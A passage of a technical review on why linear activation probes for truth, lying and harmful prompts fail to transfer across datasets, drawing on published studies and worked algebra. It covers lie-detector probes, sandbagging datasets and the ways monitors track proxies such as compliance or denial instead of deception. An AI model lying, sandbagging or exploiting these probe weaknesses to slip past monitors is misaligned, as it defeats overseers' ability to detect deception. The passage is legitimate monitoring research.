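Noise in the probe is harder to exclude. The test questions are very similar, so the answers may differ along only a few directions, and an arbitrary probe could score close to 0 or 1 by luck. But luck should produce scores above 0.5 about as often as below it. Of the nine scores for earlier probes, eight are below 0.5 on Llama and seven on Gemma 3, but only four on Gemma 4. Some individual failures may therefore be accidental. For instance, the "Are you a helpful AI?" probe scored 0.046, 0.492 and 0.970 on the three models. Luck is a much less likely explanation for the logistic probe trained on chat statements,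 which scored 0.105, 0.035 and 0.044.

The tests show what a probe responds to, but not how often this will matter in use. Suppose 95% of true answers in real traffic comply with the user's instructions, and 20% of lies do. If we pair each lie with each true answer, only 1% of pairs have a lie that complies and a true answer that doesn't, so failing on all of them would lower the AUROC by at most 0.01. But if users tell a model to lie, such pairs could be the majority.

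The three attributes also don't account for every failure. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three tests but only 0.171 on the role-play answers with a shared prompt, so something else must have inverted the ranking there.

### A mean difference that tracks the model's own judgement

In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) tested the plain mean difference for confounding between an answer's correctness and the model's own judgement of that answer. The two usually agree, so a probe for correctness might detect the model's judgement instead.

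Lu had four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answer mathematics problems and questions about film actors. For each question, Lu kept one correct and one wrong answer, then asked the model whether each was correct. Lu took the activations from the end of each answer, before asking whether it was correct, and kept only pairs with two confident judgements.

Correct answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it endorses help show whether a probe detects correctness or the model's judgement. Lu computed the mean difference between correct and wrong answers in one subject and applied it to these cases in the other. In all eight comparisons, the probe tended to rank the endorsed wrong answers higher. It transferred between subjects, but it mostly detected the model's judgement.

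A little algebra shows what decides the order. Suppose correctness contributes $\delta_c$ to the activation and endorsement contributes $\delta_j$. If the training data contain only cases where the two agree, the mean difference is their sum. The average score of wrong but endorsed answers then exceeds that of correct but rejected ones by

$$(\delta_c + \delta_j)^\top (\delta_j - \delta_c) = \lVert \delta_j \rVert^2 - \lVert \delta_c \rVert^2 .$$

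The probe tracks the feature with the longer vector, whatever the angle between the two vectors. This assumes that both vectors are the same in the source and target, which is unlikely to be exactly true for mathematics and films.

Lu kept only questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and only confident judgements, so the data don't show how common conflicts are in normal conversations. A lie detector would also face a different problem, because a lying model gives an answer that it internally represents as wrong.

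### Adding the missing combinations

Von Klinski and colleagues' new probe passed every test because they changed its training data. Two thirds of the data are simple statements presented as chat replies, half of them negated, such as "The city of Krasnodar is not in Russia." The other third are questions with an instruction to answer wrongly. For example, they used the system prompt to instruct the model to answer "No" to every question, and asked in the user message whether oxygen has the symbol O. They inserted both possible answers and labelled "Yes" as honest.

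On Llama, adding the forced wrong answers to the training data raised the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000 and the shared-prompt score from 0.885 to about 0.975. The result was the same with only the original two topics, so the extra topic wasn't responsible. The compliance score also rose on both Gemma models, from 0.035 to 0.988 on one and from 0.044 to 1.000 on the other. This is good evidence that the composition of the training data caused the compliance failure.

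It is less clear which feature of the added examples matters. Besides the instruction to answer wrongly, they introduce system prompts and one-word answers, and no experiment added the same questions without that instruction. The choice of token also affects performance. Reading the activation at the end-of-turn marker instead of the statement's last token raised the AUROC on the original role-play answers from 0.628 to 0.900.

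A mean difference might benefit less from the same data than a logistic probe. If a true statement counts as complying with "Please state a fact" and a false one doesn't, then two thirds of true examples comply and one third of false ones do, so the compliance vector still enters the mean difference with a coefficient of $g = 1/3$. A logistic probe can use the examples where truth and compliance disagree to reduce the weight on compliance further, but removing compliance from a mean difference would require half of the examples to be forced wrong answers.

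*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) models an activation as the sum of an intended concept, an unwanted concept and noise. If the training data is fully balanced, so that the unwanted concept varies independently of the other two terms, the difference of means points along the intended concept's vector, even when the two concepts' vectors are not orthogonal.

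A probe along the concept vector can still respond to an unwanted attribute. Suppose the concept vector has length 2, the attribute vector has length 4, and the angle between them is 60 degrees. The attribute then changes the score exactly as much as the concept does. If every negative test example has the attribute and no positive one does, the mean difference from balanced training data has an AUROC of 0.5. With unit noise in every direction, a Fisher direction from the same data would have an AUROC of 0.83, because the attribute varies within each class and the Fisher direction gives less weight to such variation.

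This may partly explain why balancing didn't fix the correctness probe in Lu's experiments. Lu computed the difference between correct and wrong answers separately for endorsed and rejected answers, then averaged the two. This removes the judgement vector from the source mean difference, but the resulting direction still ranked conflict cases in the other subject below chance in every comparison. Correctness may have different vectors for mathematics and films. If the vector learned from mathematics overlaps with the judgement vector for films, the ranking on conflict cases will tend to invert.

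### Labels that leave only an interaction

A well-chosen labeling scheme can balance many attributes across the two classes at once, including ones nobody has thought of. Bhandari and colleagues designed their labels to do this. Their probes detect whether an appended "True" or "False" correctly describes a model's answer to a trivia question. The positives are correct answers followed by "True" and wrong answers followed by "False". The negatives are the other two combinations, and all four combinations are equally common.

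Every answer can appear once with each word, so its length, style and topic don't predict the label, and neither does the word alone. This is the exclusive-or case in a new form. If correctness and the appended word contributed separate vectors and nothing else, the class averages would be equal. Let $x_T$ and $x_F$ be the activations for the same answer followed by "True" and by "False". The mean difference is

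$$\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(E[x_T - x_F \mid \text{correct}] - E[x_T - x_F \mid \text{wrong}]\Big).$$

It contains only the interaction, which is the difference between the effect of "True" on the model after a correct answer and its effect after a wrong one. An attribute such as length can still contribute to it, but only if the attribute correlates with correctness and changes how the model processes "True".

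The cancelled attributes still make the activations vary within each class, so the mean difference may have a small signal amid a lot of noise. On held-out data from the training distribution, LDA scored higher than the mean difference on Qwen, Gemma (0.767 against 0.657) and Llama (0.656 against 0.552). When LDA used only each entry's own variance and ignored the correlations between entries, it lost most of its advantage over chance on some layers.

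The earlier comparison covered only linear probes. The study also trained a small neural network on the same labels, and another on ordinary labels for correct and wrong answers:

| Model | Test set | Difference of means | Better of LDA and logistic | Neural network | Neural network, ordinary labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | HaluEval | 0.616 | 0.703 | 0.745 | 0.654 |
| Gemma-2-2B | PopQA | not significant | 0.558 | 0.653 | 0.541 |
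| Llama-3.2-3B | HaluEval | 0.597 | 0.633 | 0.710 | 0.694 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | PopQA | 0.589 | 0.661 | 0.678 | 0.642 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | HaluEval | 0.671 | 0.643 | 0.678 | 0.607 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | PopQA | 0.672 | 0.595 | 0.573 | 0.585 |

The neural network with the new labels did best in five of six cases, but the mean difference nearly matched it on Qwen's HaluEval answers and clearly beat every other method on Qwen's PopQA answers. Requests for clarification make up 15.6% of Qwen's PopQA responses, compared with about 1% of the training data. These requests can't fully explain the mean difference's success there, because Llama asked for clarification even more often, in 21.7% of responses, and its mean difference did worse than LDA. A developer would have had little reason to choose Qwen's mean difference in advance, since it barely beat chance on the validation data.

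Probes trained with ordinary labels did better on the training distribution for Gemma and Llama, but probes trained with the new labels transferred better in five of six cases. This would be expected if ordinary labels let a probe exploit dataset-specific shortcuts. However, the probes with ordinary labels also read a different token, the last one of the answer, so either the labels or the token could explain the difference.

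Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that the neural network could also succeed by detecting a surface cue such as length and itself computing the exclusive-or of that cue and the appended word. A linear probe cannot combine two separate features this way, so it succeeds with these labels only if the model has already combined something about the answer with the word. A linear probe's AUROC may therefore be better evidence of a representation of correctness, even if it is lower.

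The design also requires a monitor to append a word to each answer and run the model on the result. Without the appended word, the mean difference performed no better than chance on Gemma and Qwen and reached only 0.561 on Llama.

### Covering more kinds of conversation

A simpler defence against unknown attributes is to train on many kinds of conversation and hope that their peculiarities average out. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) measures how much this helps for three concepts: high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. The study varies the kinds of conversation in the training set but not how strongly an attribute is associated with the label, so it doesn't test confounding directly.

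Each concept had four to six kinds of conversation. High-stakes situations, for instance, included clinical notes and records of software tool use. For each kind, Checkervarty trained linear probes on the full set and on the set without that kind, then compared how much the probes improved as the training set grew. A separate test trained a probe on one kind and applied it to the others. The study ran both tests on conversations written by language models and on samples from existing datasets:

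| Measure | Data | High-stakes | Harmful | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of improvement kept without the tested kind | Generated | 95% | 90% | 67% |
| Share of improvement kept without the tested kind | Existing datasets | 95% | 76% | 51% |
| AUROC on other kinds, trained probe | Generated | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| AUROC on other kinds, trained probe | Existing datasets | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
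| AUROC on other kinds, class-mean direction | Generated | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| AUROC on other kinds, class-mean direction | Existing datasets | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Leaving some kinds of examples out of the training data matters much more for probes that detect instruction-following than for probes that detect high-stakes situations. One likely reason is that a reply can fail to follow instructions in unrelated ways, such as refusing a harmless request or answering an earlier question again. If each kind of failure has its own vector, training on one gives little information about the others.

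The angles between the mean differences didn't predict this ordering. The mean differences for different kinds were about equally close to perpendicular for all three concepts, but on generated data they transferred far better for high-stakes situations. Under the SNR formula, even a small cosine is enough for good transfer if the target classes are far apart relative to the spread of scores along the probe.

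Class-mean directions did about as well as trained probes on generated conversations. On existing datasets, their AUROC was 0.25 lower than that of trained probes for high-stakes situations and 0.12 lower for harmful replies. A developer who tested the high-stakes direction only on generated conversations would have expected an AUROC of 0.95 on a new kind of conversation, but it was 0.62 on the existing datasets. Generated examples may vary less within each class, or contain the same obvious cues in every kind of conversation. Either would make a class-mean direction look more robust than it is.

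## Transfer results across kinds of truth, lies and topics

Most published transfer studies train a probe on one dataset and report its AUROC or accuracy on another, but omit the means and variances needed to explain failures. The scores still narrow down the causes. An AUROC well below 0.5 suggests a rotated mean difference or a reversed attribute, while a fair AUROC with almost no recall suggests a misplaced threshold. An AUROC near 0.5 is ambiguous, and accuracy combines direction errors and threshold errors.

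### Statements and their negations

In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann found that truth probes trained on affirmative statements fail on statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark plotted the activations and found that in LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separate along one direction, and statements of the form "x is smaller than y" separate along the opposite one. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both separate along the same direction. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the directions for statements about cities and for their negations are opposite in early layers, roughly perpendicular at layer 12 and aligned later.

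A single correlated attribute can produce all of these patterns. The attribute discussed earlier, a close association between the city and the country, enters the two mean differences with opposite signs. If truth contributes a vector $\delta_c$ and association contributes $\delta_a$, the mean differences are $\delta_c + \delta_a$ and $\delta_c - \delta_a$, and

$$(\delta_c + \delta_a)^\top(\delta_c - \delta_a) = \lVert\delta_c\rVert^2 - \lVert\delta_a\rVert^2 .$$

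The directions are opposed while the association vector is longer than the truth vector, perpendicular when the two are equally long, and aligned once the truth vector is longer. Marks and Tegmark suggest the same cause, that early layers represent something like association and later layers represent something closer to truth.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that at layer 7, a direction whose sign flips with negation explains about 0.38 of the truth-related variance, while a general truth direction explains about 0.1. By the middle layers, the general direction dominates. If the two directions are perpendicular and their shares of variance are proportional to their squared lengths, the mean differences for affirmative and negated statements have a cosine of about −0.58 at layer 7. A difference-of-means probe built at that layer from affirmative statements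 would rank most true-false pairs of negated statements wrongly.

Text probability is the clearest case of a reversed attribute. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on text that contained no true or false statements and ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. Probes trained this way can learn how probable text is, but not whether it is true. They were accurate on Spanish translations, where probability and truth have a correlation of 0.95, but did worse than chance on some datasets where the correlation is negative.

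Training probes on statements together with their opposites improved transfer, as the theory predicts. For cities, most of the gain was on other negated statements, so the probes might just have needed examples containing "not". That can't explain the gain from combining "larger than" with "smaller than", since neither template contains "not". In the two larger models, probes trained on that combination were more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations, regardless of the method used to train them.

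Difference-of-means probes transferred about as well as logistic ones in the two larger models and worse in the 7-billion-parameter one. All these scores are accuracies, which depend on the threshold, but Marks and Tegmark centre the data and set the threshold at zero. If they centre each test set on its own mean, as they do for their plots, threshold errors should be small. In the largest model, the difference-of-means probe trained on cities and negated cities together transferred poorly, which remains unexplained.

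### Separating truth from polarity

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) describes the same geometry with two vectors, a general truth direction $t_G$ and a polarity-sensitive one $t_P$. True and false affirmative statements separate along one combination of the two vectors, and true and false negated statements separate along another. Bürger et al. found the plane spanned by these vectors in several model families, including Llama and Gemma.

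Their account and the association account predict the same results for cities, because the polarity-sensitive vector is present when a statement is true and affirmative or false and negated, and those are exactly the statements that name the right country. The number statements fit better with an explanation based on an attribute such as "the first number is bigger", because their direction flips without any negation.

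Bürger and colleagues built a detector called TTPD from simple affirmative and negated statements, then tested it on 52 scenarios in which LLaMA3-8B itself lies. *Truth is Universal* reports an accuracy of 95% for TTPD, 79% for logistic regression and 73% for contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite answers. A later presentation by Bürger and colleagues reports 93.8% accuracy for a linear classifier on these scenarios.

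Without AUROCs, we cannot tell whether the logistic probe's lower score came from its direction or its threshold. TTPD also receives polarity labels, which an ordinary probe does not. It is also not necessarily a difference-of-means probe. The version used in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) predicts the truth labels from the activations by least squares, which gives the Fisher direction when there are two classes and the covariance is invertible.

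*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that transfer to negated statements depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. In its experiments, probes are trained on affirmative statements about six topics and tested on the negated versions, and any AUROC above 0.5 counts as success. This criterion tests only whether the gap kept its sign, so a probe could pass with a $t_G$ barely longer than $t_P$ and still be of little use as a detector.

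### Models that make errors on cue

Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, fine-tuned models to judge sums correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and incorrectly when it mentions Bob. Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so he counts "3 + 29 = 42" as true. Mallen and Belrose trained probes on Alice's easy sums, in which the shorter number has at most two digits. They tested the probes on Bob's hard sums, in which the shorter number has at least four digits. The model's own output is wrong on these test sums.

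In Alice's examples, the correct answer is also the answer the model will give, so a probe trained on them could learn either. In middle layers, the probes still identified the correct answer when Bob was in the prompt. In later layers, the supervised probes often followed the model's output instead and scored well below chance. This fits a reversed attribute, because the vector for the coming output probably becomes more prominent as the model gets closer to producing it.

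Mallen and Belrose therefore pick the earliest layer at which a probe reaches 95% of its best above-chance AUROC on source data. The rule needs no target data and avoids most of the inverted layers.

The first version of the paper recommended difference-of-means, and a later version, with 12 datasets instead of one, recommended logistic regression on contrast pairs. The later scores give the share of the AUROC gap between truthful and untruthful contexts that each probe recovers:

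| Probe | First version, AUROC on addition | Later version, share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Logistic | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| LDA | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Logistic on contrast pairs | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The winning probe takes a different input from the others, so this apparent reversal is not a like-for-like comparison. It reads activations from a contrast pair, which is two copies of the prompt with "True" appended to one and "False" to the other. The probe can subtract whatever the copies share, such as the numbers in the sum, which reduces the variance in its scores. Among the three probes that read the same token, the mean difference comes first in both versions, although its lead over ordinary logistic regression shrinks to 0.01. On addition, it still beats that probe in the later version. The new datasets thus mostly removed an advantage specific to addition.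 Neither version tests a mean difference computed from contrast pairs.

The low LDA scores are weak evidence that correcting for covariance hurts under shift. In the first version, each probe had 4,096 training examples, which equals the number of activation dimensions in the 7-billion-parameter Llama and Mistral models. An unregularised covariance estimate for those models would therefore be nearly useless even without any shift.

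### Eight kinds of probe on eighteen datasets

*How well do truth probes generalise?*, a forum post from 2024, compares eight ways of finding a truth direction in Llama-2-13b-chat. It covers about 1,500 probes, one for each combination of method, dataset and layer, and each probe was tested on all 18 datasets. Probes were scored by recovered accuracy, which is a probe's accuracy divided by that of the best probe trained on the test dataset itself.

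The best of the 1,500 probes was a difference-of-means probe at layer 21, trained on questions about the topic of encyclopaedia entries, with an average recovered accuracy of 92.8%. This is little evidence that the method is better, since one probe had to rank first and most methods had similar averages. LDA was the exception and clearly did worst on new datasets. Samuel Marks reported in a comment that LDA had also transferred worse than the mean difference in his experiments, even though it did better on the training distribution.

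Sampling error in the covariance can't easily explain why LDA gains on new examples from the source dataset but loses on other datasets, because it would hurt LDA on the source dataset too. More likely, LDA's covariance correction cancelled noise specific to the source dataset and gave weight to directions that were noisier in the others. Sampling error could still have made the loss larger, since there were only 400 training questions for 5,120 dimensions.

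The scoring method also makes transfer look easier than it would be for a monitor. For most datasets, a probe counted as correct if it scored the right answer above a wrong answer to the same question. This requires no threshold, and it cancels any part of the score that the two answers share. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers differ by 2 on average, with a variance of 1 from the answer and 3 from the question. The probe then ranks 92% of same-question pairs correctly, but its AUROC across questions is only 0.76. The post's results therefore don't measure threshold errors, and they miss much of the variance that a change of topic would add.

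Recovered accuracy has no fixed chance level. If the best probe trained on a two-choice dataset were 62.5% accurate, a coin flip would recover 80% of that accuracy. In the middle and late layers, 36% of probes recovered more than 80%, but the post doesn't list the best probes' accuracies, so some of these results may be closer to chance than they seem.

### New kinds of lies

In July 2026, Moustafa, Feser and Mai, in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, published one of the few tables that put a plain mean difference next to other probes on several kinds of lies. They trained probes for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B on data that included 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a collection of deceptive and truthful replies. The four test sets come from the Liars' Bench benchmark:

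- In Convincing Game, a prompt tells the model to persuade the user of something false about itself, for example that it is human.
- In Gender Secret, a fine-tuned model denies knowing the user's gender.
- In Harm-Pressure Choice, the model picks a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question on a hazardous subject.
- In Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report, it denies knowing the answer to such a question.

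The table gives AUROC, followed by recall at the default threshold, for layers 20% and 66% of the way through the model. The "truth and polarity" probe works in a plane like the one Bürger and colleagues describe.

| Test set | Depth | Difference of means | Logistic | Truth and polarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | 20% | 0.62 / 0.97 | 0.76 / 0.91 | 0.73 / 0.86 |
| Convincing Game | 66% | 0.44 / 0.90 | 0.84 / 0.99 | 0.80 / 0.98 |
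| Gender Secret | 20% | 0.44 / 0.05 | 0.40 / 0.08 | 0.41 / 0.06 |
| Gender Secret | 66% | 0.50 / 0.00 | 0.56 / 0.10 | 0.61 / 0.00 |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | 20% | 0.62 / 0.00 | 0.64 / 0.96 | 0.64 / 0.39 |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | 66% | 0.31 / 0.00 | 0.31 / 0.76 | 0.32 / 0.66 |
| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | 20% | 0.14 / 0.01 | 0.14 / 0.01 | 0.14 / 0.01 |
| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | 66% | 0.19 / 0.00 | 0.13 / 0.00 | 0.15 / 0.00 |

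At the earlier layer, the mean-difference probe has an AUROC of 0.62 on both Convincing Game and Harm-Pressure Choice, yet it catches 97% of the lies in the first and none in the second. It separates lies from honest replies equally poorly on both, so the difference in recall must come from where the scores lie relative to the threshold. The 97% recall isn't a success, because if the scores for lies and honest replies are Gaussian with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.62 implies that the probe also flags about 93% of honest replies. By the same calculation, the logistic probe catches 96% of the lies in Harm-Pressure Choice but also flags about 89% of honest replies. Moustafa and colleagues don't report false-alarm rates, so these estimates can't be checked.

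At the deeper layer, the mean difference fails on Convincing Game with a score of 0.44, while logistic regression scores 0.84. Both probes used the same training data, so that data contained a direction that transfers. The mean difference could have missed it because an attribute of the DolusChat replies dominates the class averages, or because its scores vary too much on the new prompts. The means and variances of the scores would distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't give them. The Gender Secret results are equally ambiguous because they are close to 0.5.

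By contrast, every probe in the table ranks Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report backwards. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents denying hazardous knowledge in the opposite way to a direct fabrication. But the reversal may only reflect whether a response denies knowledge. In Al Zami and colleagues' version of this dataset, checking only for such denials gave an AUROC of 0.916, so a probe that gives denials low deception scores would have an AUROC near 0.1. A probe trained on fabrications could easily learn to score denials this way, because fabrications assert things.

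Moustafa and colleagues' comparison of five training sets with different mixtures of lies gives some support to this explanation. Probes trained on the set whose only DolusChat lies were omissions transferred best to Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report at both depths, and omissions, like denials, withhold information. But the comparison used only logistic probes, and the inversion was much weaker in a second model, Gemma-2-27B, where the mean difference scored 0.37.

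### An inversion repeated across small models

Logistic probes on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters also invert, this time between role-played lies and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). The texts come from three datasets that the safety organisation Apollo Research created with Llama-3.3-70B. The probes average 0.88 to 0.91 when tested on the same dataset they were trained on, but the 30 scores across datasets average 0.468.

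This average combines two different results. Probes trained on role-play rank sandbagging backwards in all five models, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273, so the gap has the wrong sign for this pair of datasets. The other 25 scores average about 0.52, which is little transfer, and AUROC can't identify the reasons for it.

The most obvious possible explanation for the inversion is format, since the role-play replies are free text and the sandbagging replies are multiple-choice answers. Detection within the sandbagging dataset is nearly perfect even with the smallest model, which suggests that the dataset contains an easy cue. The small models were also given these lies as input and did not generate them, so their activations may reflect how they interpret the text more than an intention to deceive.

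Yoo and Skapars found a milder failure with what seems to be the same change in data. Their role-play probe for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.606 on underperformance, compared with 0.157 here for the same model. The two experiments used replies from different models, which was apparently enough to change the sign of the gap.

### The prompt behind a deception probe

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 logistic probes to find out which design choices matter most. Each factual statement in their training data appears twice, once after a system prompt asking for honesty and once after one asking for deception. In Gemma 2 9B, the choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. In Llama 3.3 70B, the choice of prompts explained 71.0%.

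For a mean difference, much of this would follow from the design. Both classes contain the same statements, so the content cancels and only the average effect of switching prompts remains:

$$\delta = E[x \mid \text{deceptive prompt}] - E[x \mid \text{honest prompt}] .$$

New prompts replace $\delta$, but new facts change it only if the prompt affects them differently from the old facts. The logistic probes behaved similarly. The exact percentages are less informative, because a factor explains more variance when the experiment varies it more widely. Natarajan and colleagues tried dozens of prompt pairs but only three layers of Gemma, all in the middle or later part of the model.

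With the researchers' default prompts, which ask the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, the probe had an AUROC of 0.374 on a set of MASK questions whose answers the model knows. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company, and the probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest that the probe classifies true answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

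The training data could have caused this. A true statement after "pretend you are a deceptive person" departs from the assigned role, while the same statement after the honest prompt fits it. If most of the training statements were true, the deceptive class would mostly contain replies that depart from their role. On MASK, the honest answers depart from the role instead, so the attribute reverses, much like the compliance attribute that von Klinski and colleagues tested. Natarajan and colleagues dropped the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe couldn't see how it ended, which should weaken this effect but may not remove it.

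Prompts about being dishonest under pressure raised the AUROC on this dataset to 0.697. Part of such a gain could be luck, because the researchers used the test labels to pick the best of many probes. To check, they split each dataset in half and picked the best probe on one half. That probe was also the best on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with 6% by chance. For the MASK questions, they picked the same probe in nine of ten random splits, so that improvement is probably real.

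### Changes of language and topic

Deception datasets differ from each other in many ways at once. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made more controlled changes to eight datasets, for example by translating the prompts or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. They compared logistic probes on raw activations with probes on the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. The logistic probes on raw activations usually transferred better. They did not test a difference-of-means probe on raw activations, so the result is not direct evidence about how one would transfer.

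Kantamneni and colleagues' feature probes do use class means, though. Each probe is a logistic regression on the features whose averages differ most between the classes. One such feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French. When they translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one.

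This is unusually direct evidence of a shrinking mean difference, because the feature lost its signal on the new data and the AUROC fell towards 0.5 without inverting. It is also covariate shift, because the language of the text changes but the label still records whether the prompt mentions a living room.

Correlated attributes explained less of the loss. For three of the tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues asked a language model to rank eight features by relevance, then removed the ones that seemed spurious. Keeping only the top feature raised the AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but lowered it by 0.077 on the third. These changes are small compared with the drop from source to target data.

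### Whether there is one direction to find

Another possible explanation for all these failures is that language models have no single direction for truth or deception, so probes trained on different datasets learn different things. Natarajan and colleagues take this view of deception and recommend matching probes to specific threats. Their best single probe improved the average AUROC over ten datasets from 0.689 to 0.721, while choosing the best probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797.

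The inversions require the source and target mean differences to share a component with opposite signs. If the vectors for two kinds of lies were perpendicular, a probe for one would score about 0.5 on the other, but the observed scores are consistently 0.14, or 0.16 to 0.27 in five models. The shared component could be an attribute such as format or denial.

The opposite claim, that the model represents all lies along one shared direction, is also hard to establish from a probe that works on many datasets. Suppose four kinds of lies have perpendicular vectors, each 4 long, with unit noise in every direction. A probe along their sum has an SNR of $4/\sqrt{4} = 2$ on each kind and an AUROC of 0.92, even though the model represents the four kinds separately. With 40 kinds, the AUROC falls to 0.67. The probe that Ying and colleagues trained on all their datasets at once therefore shows that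 a usable common direction exists, but not that the model has a single concept of lying.

Transfer to datasets outside the training mixture is better evidence, because a sum of unrelated vectors would not help there. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) describes training on more than 40 datasets. Adding different datasets clearly improved performance on new tasks and domains, while adding more examples mattered less.

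Suppose each dataset's mean difference is the sum of a shared vector of length 1 and a dataset-specific vector of length 2, with all these vectors perpendicular. The mean difference from one dataset then has a cosine of 0.20 with that of a new dataset, regardless of how many examples the first dataset contains. Averaging the mean differences of 40 datasets cancels most of the specific parts and raises the cosine to 0.43. If the noise is equal in all directions and a probe along the new dataset's own mean difference would have an SNR of 6, the AUROC on the new dataset rises from 0.80 to 0.96. More datasets can't raise the cosine above 0.45, because the new dataset's specific part remains unknown.

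Studies that probe only one layer can also underestimate how similar two tasks' truth directions are. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* finds that truth becomes linearly separable at different depths, depending on whether the model only has to recall a fact or has to reason in several steps. At a layer where truth is linearly separable for one task but not the other, the two mean differences can look unrelated even if they align in later layers.

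A truth direction that passes many tests may still combine several features. In a discussion of *Truth is Universal*, a reader asked whether the general truth direction might include a feature that flips for French text, just as the polarity-sensitive direction flips for negated statements. The paper's author replied that this can't be ruled out without testing every possible shift, but pointed to successful transfer to new topics, statement types and real lies. If such a feature exists, a mean difference computed only from English statements includes it in full, and it can't be detected from the English data.

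## Transfer results on new attacks, long inputs and production-like traffic

A monitor for harmful requests has to catch prompts unlike any its builders collected. Published results range from near-total failure to perfect transfer. None of the main tests uses a difference-of-means probe, but they are still relevant to the theory because, for any linear probe, new data can change the direction of the difference between class means, shrink that difference, or move scores across the threshold.

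### Harmful prompts from other datasets

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, report one of the worst failures. They trained support vector machines, which look for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes, on the last-layer activation of each prompt's last token. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. Accuracy on held-out prompts from the same datasets was at least 98.8% in all seven models.

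They then tested the probes on harmless prompts from Dolly and on harmful ones from HarmBench and AdvBench. The table converts some of their accuracies into the share of prompts that each probe flagged as harmful:

| Model | Harmful training set | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
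| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

Wang and colleagues summarise the losses as 15 to 99 percentage points of accuracy. Their individual results show much smaller losses on Dolly (4 to 21 points) than on the two harmful sets (56 to 99 points).

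### What an accuracy near zero can mean

HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, so accuracy on it is recall at the training threshold. A probe that flagged nothing would score 0% on HarmBench and 100% on Dolly. An accuracy near zero is therefore much weaker evidence of an inverted ranking than an AUROC near zero.

Pairing a harmful set with Dolly gives a recall $r$ and a false-alarm rate $f$ at the same threshold. Lowering the threshold can't reduce either rate and raising it can't increase either, so

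$$r(1-f) \;\le\; \text{AUROC} \;\le\; 1 - f(1-r).$$

For the Gemma probe in the last row, the AUROC on HarmBench could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 0.90. It would be near 0.90 if the harmful prompts all scored just below the threshold and most Dolly prompts scored far lower, and near 0 if nearly every Dolly prompt outscored the harmful ones.

Assuming that the scores are Gaussian with equal spreads gives a narrower answer. Under that assumption, a probe that flags a smaller share of harmful prompts than of harmless ones also tends to score harmful prompts lower, so its ranking is inverted. This happens in 14 of the 28 comparisons (seven models, two training sets and two harmful test sets). The implied AUROCs range from 0.23 to 0.73, excluding the case with zero recall.

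However, this inference depends heavily on the assumption that the two sets of scores have equal spreads. AdvBench consists of short requests with similar wording, so its scores may well vary less than Dolly's. For the Gemma probe with 1.2% recall on AdvBench, the average harmful prompt scores higher than the average Dolly prompt if the standard deviation of the harmful scores is less than 56% of Dolly's.

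The threshold is clearly wrong for the new data. The direction is probably also much worse than it was on the training datasets, since even the highest estimate is only 0.73. We don't yet know whether the direction inverted, but computing an AUROC for HarmBench against Dolly would settle that without new prompts.

The pattern could arise because the probe learned to detect questions instead of harmful content. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, whereas most prompts in Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench are instructions. A probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions and Alpaca that detects questions would miss harmful instructions and raise false alarms on any questions in Dolly. Wang and colleagues could test this explanation with SimpleQA and NaturalQuestions, two collections of harmless questions they already had. If it is right, the probe should flag most of these questions.

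### Tests for surface patterns

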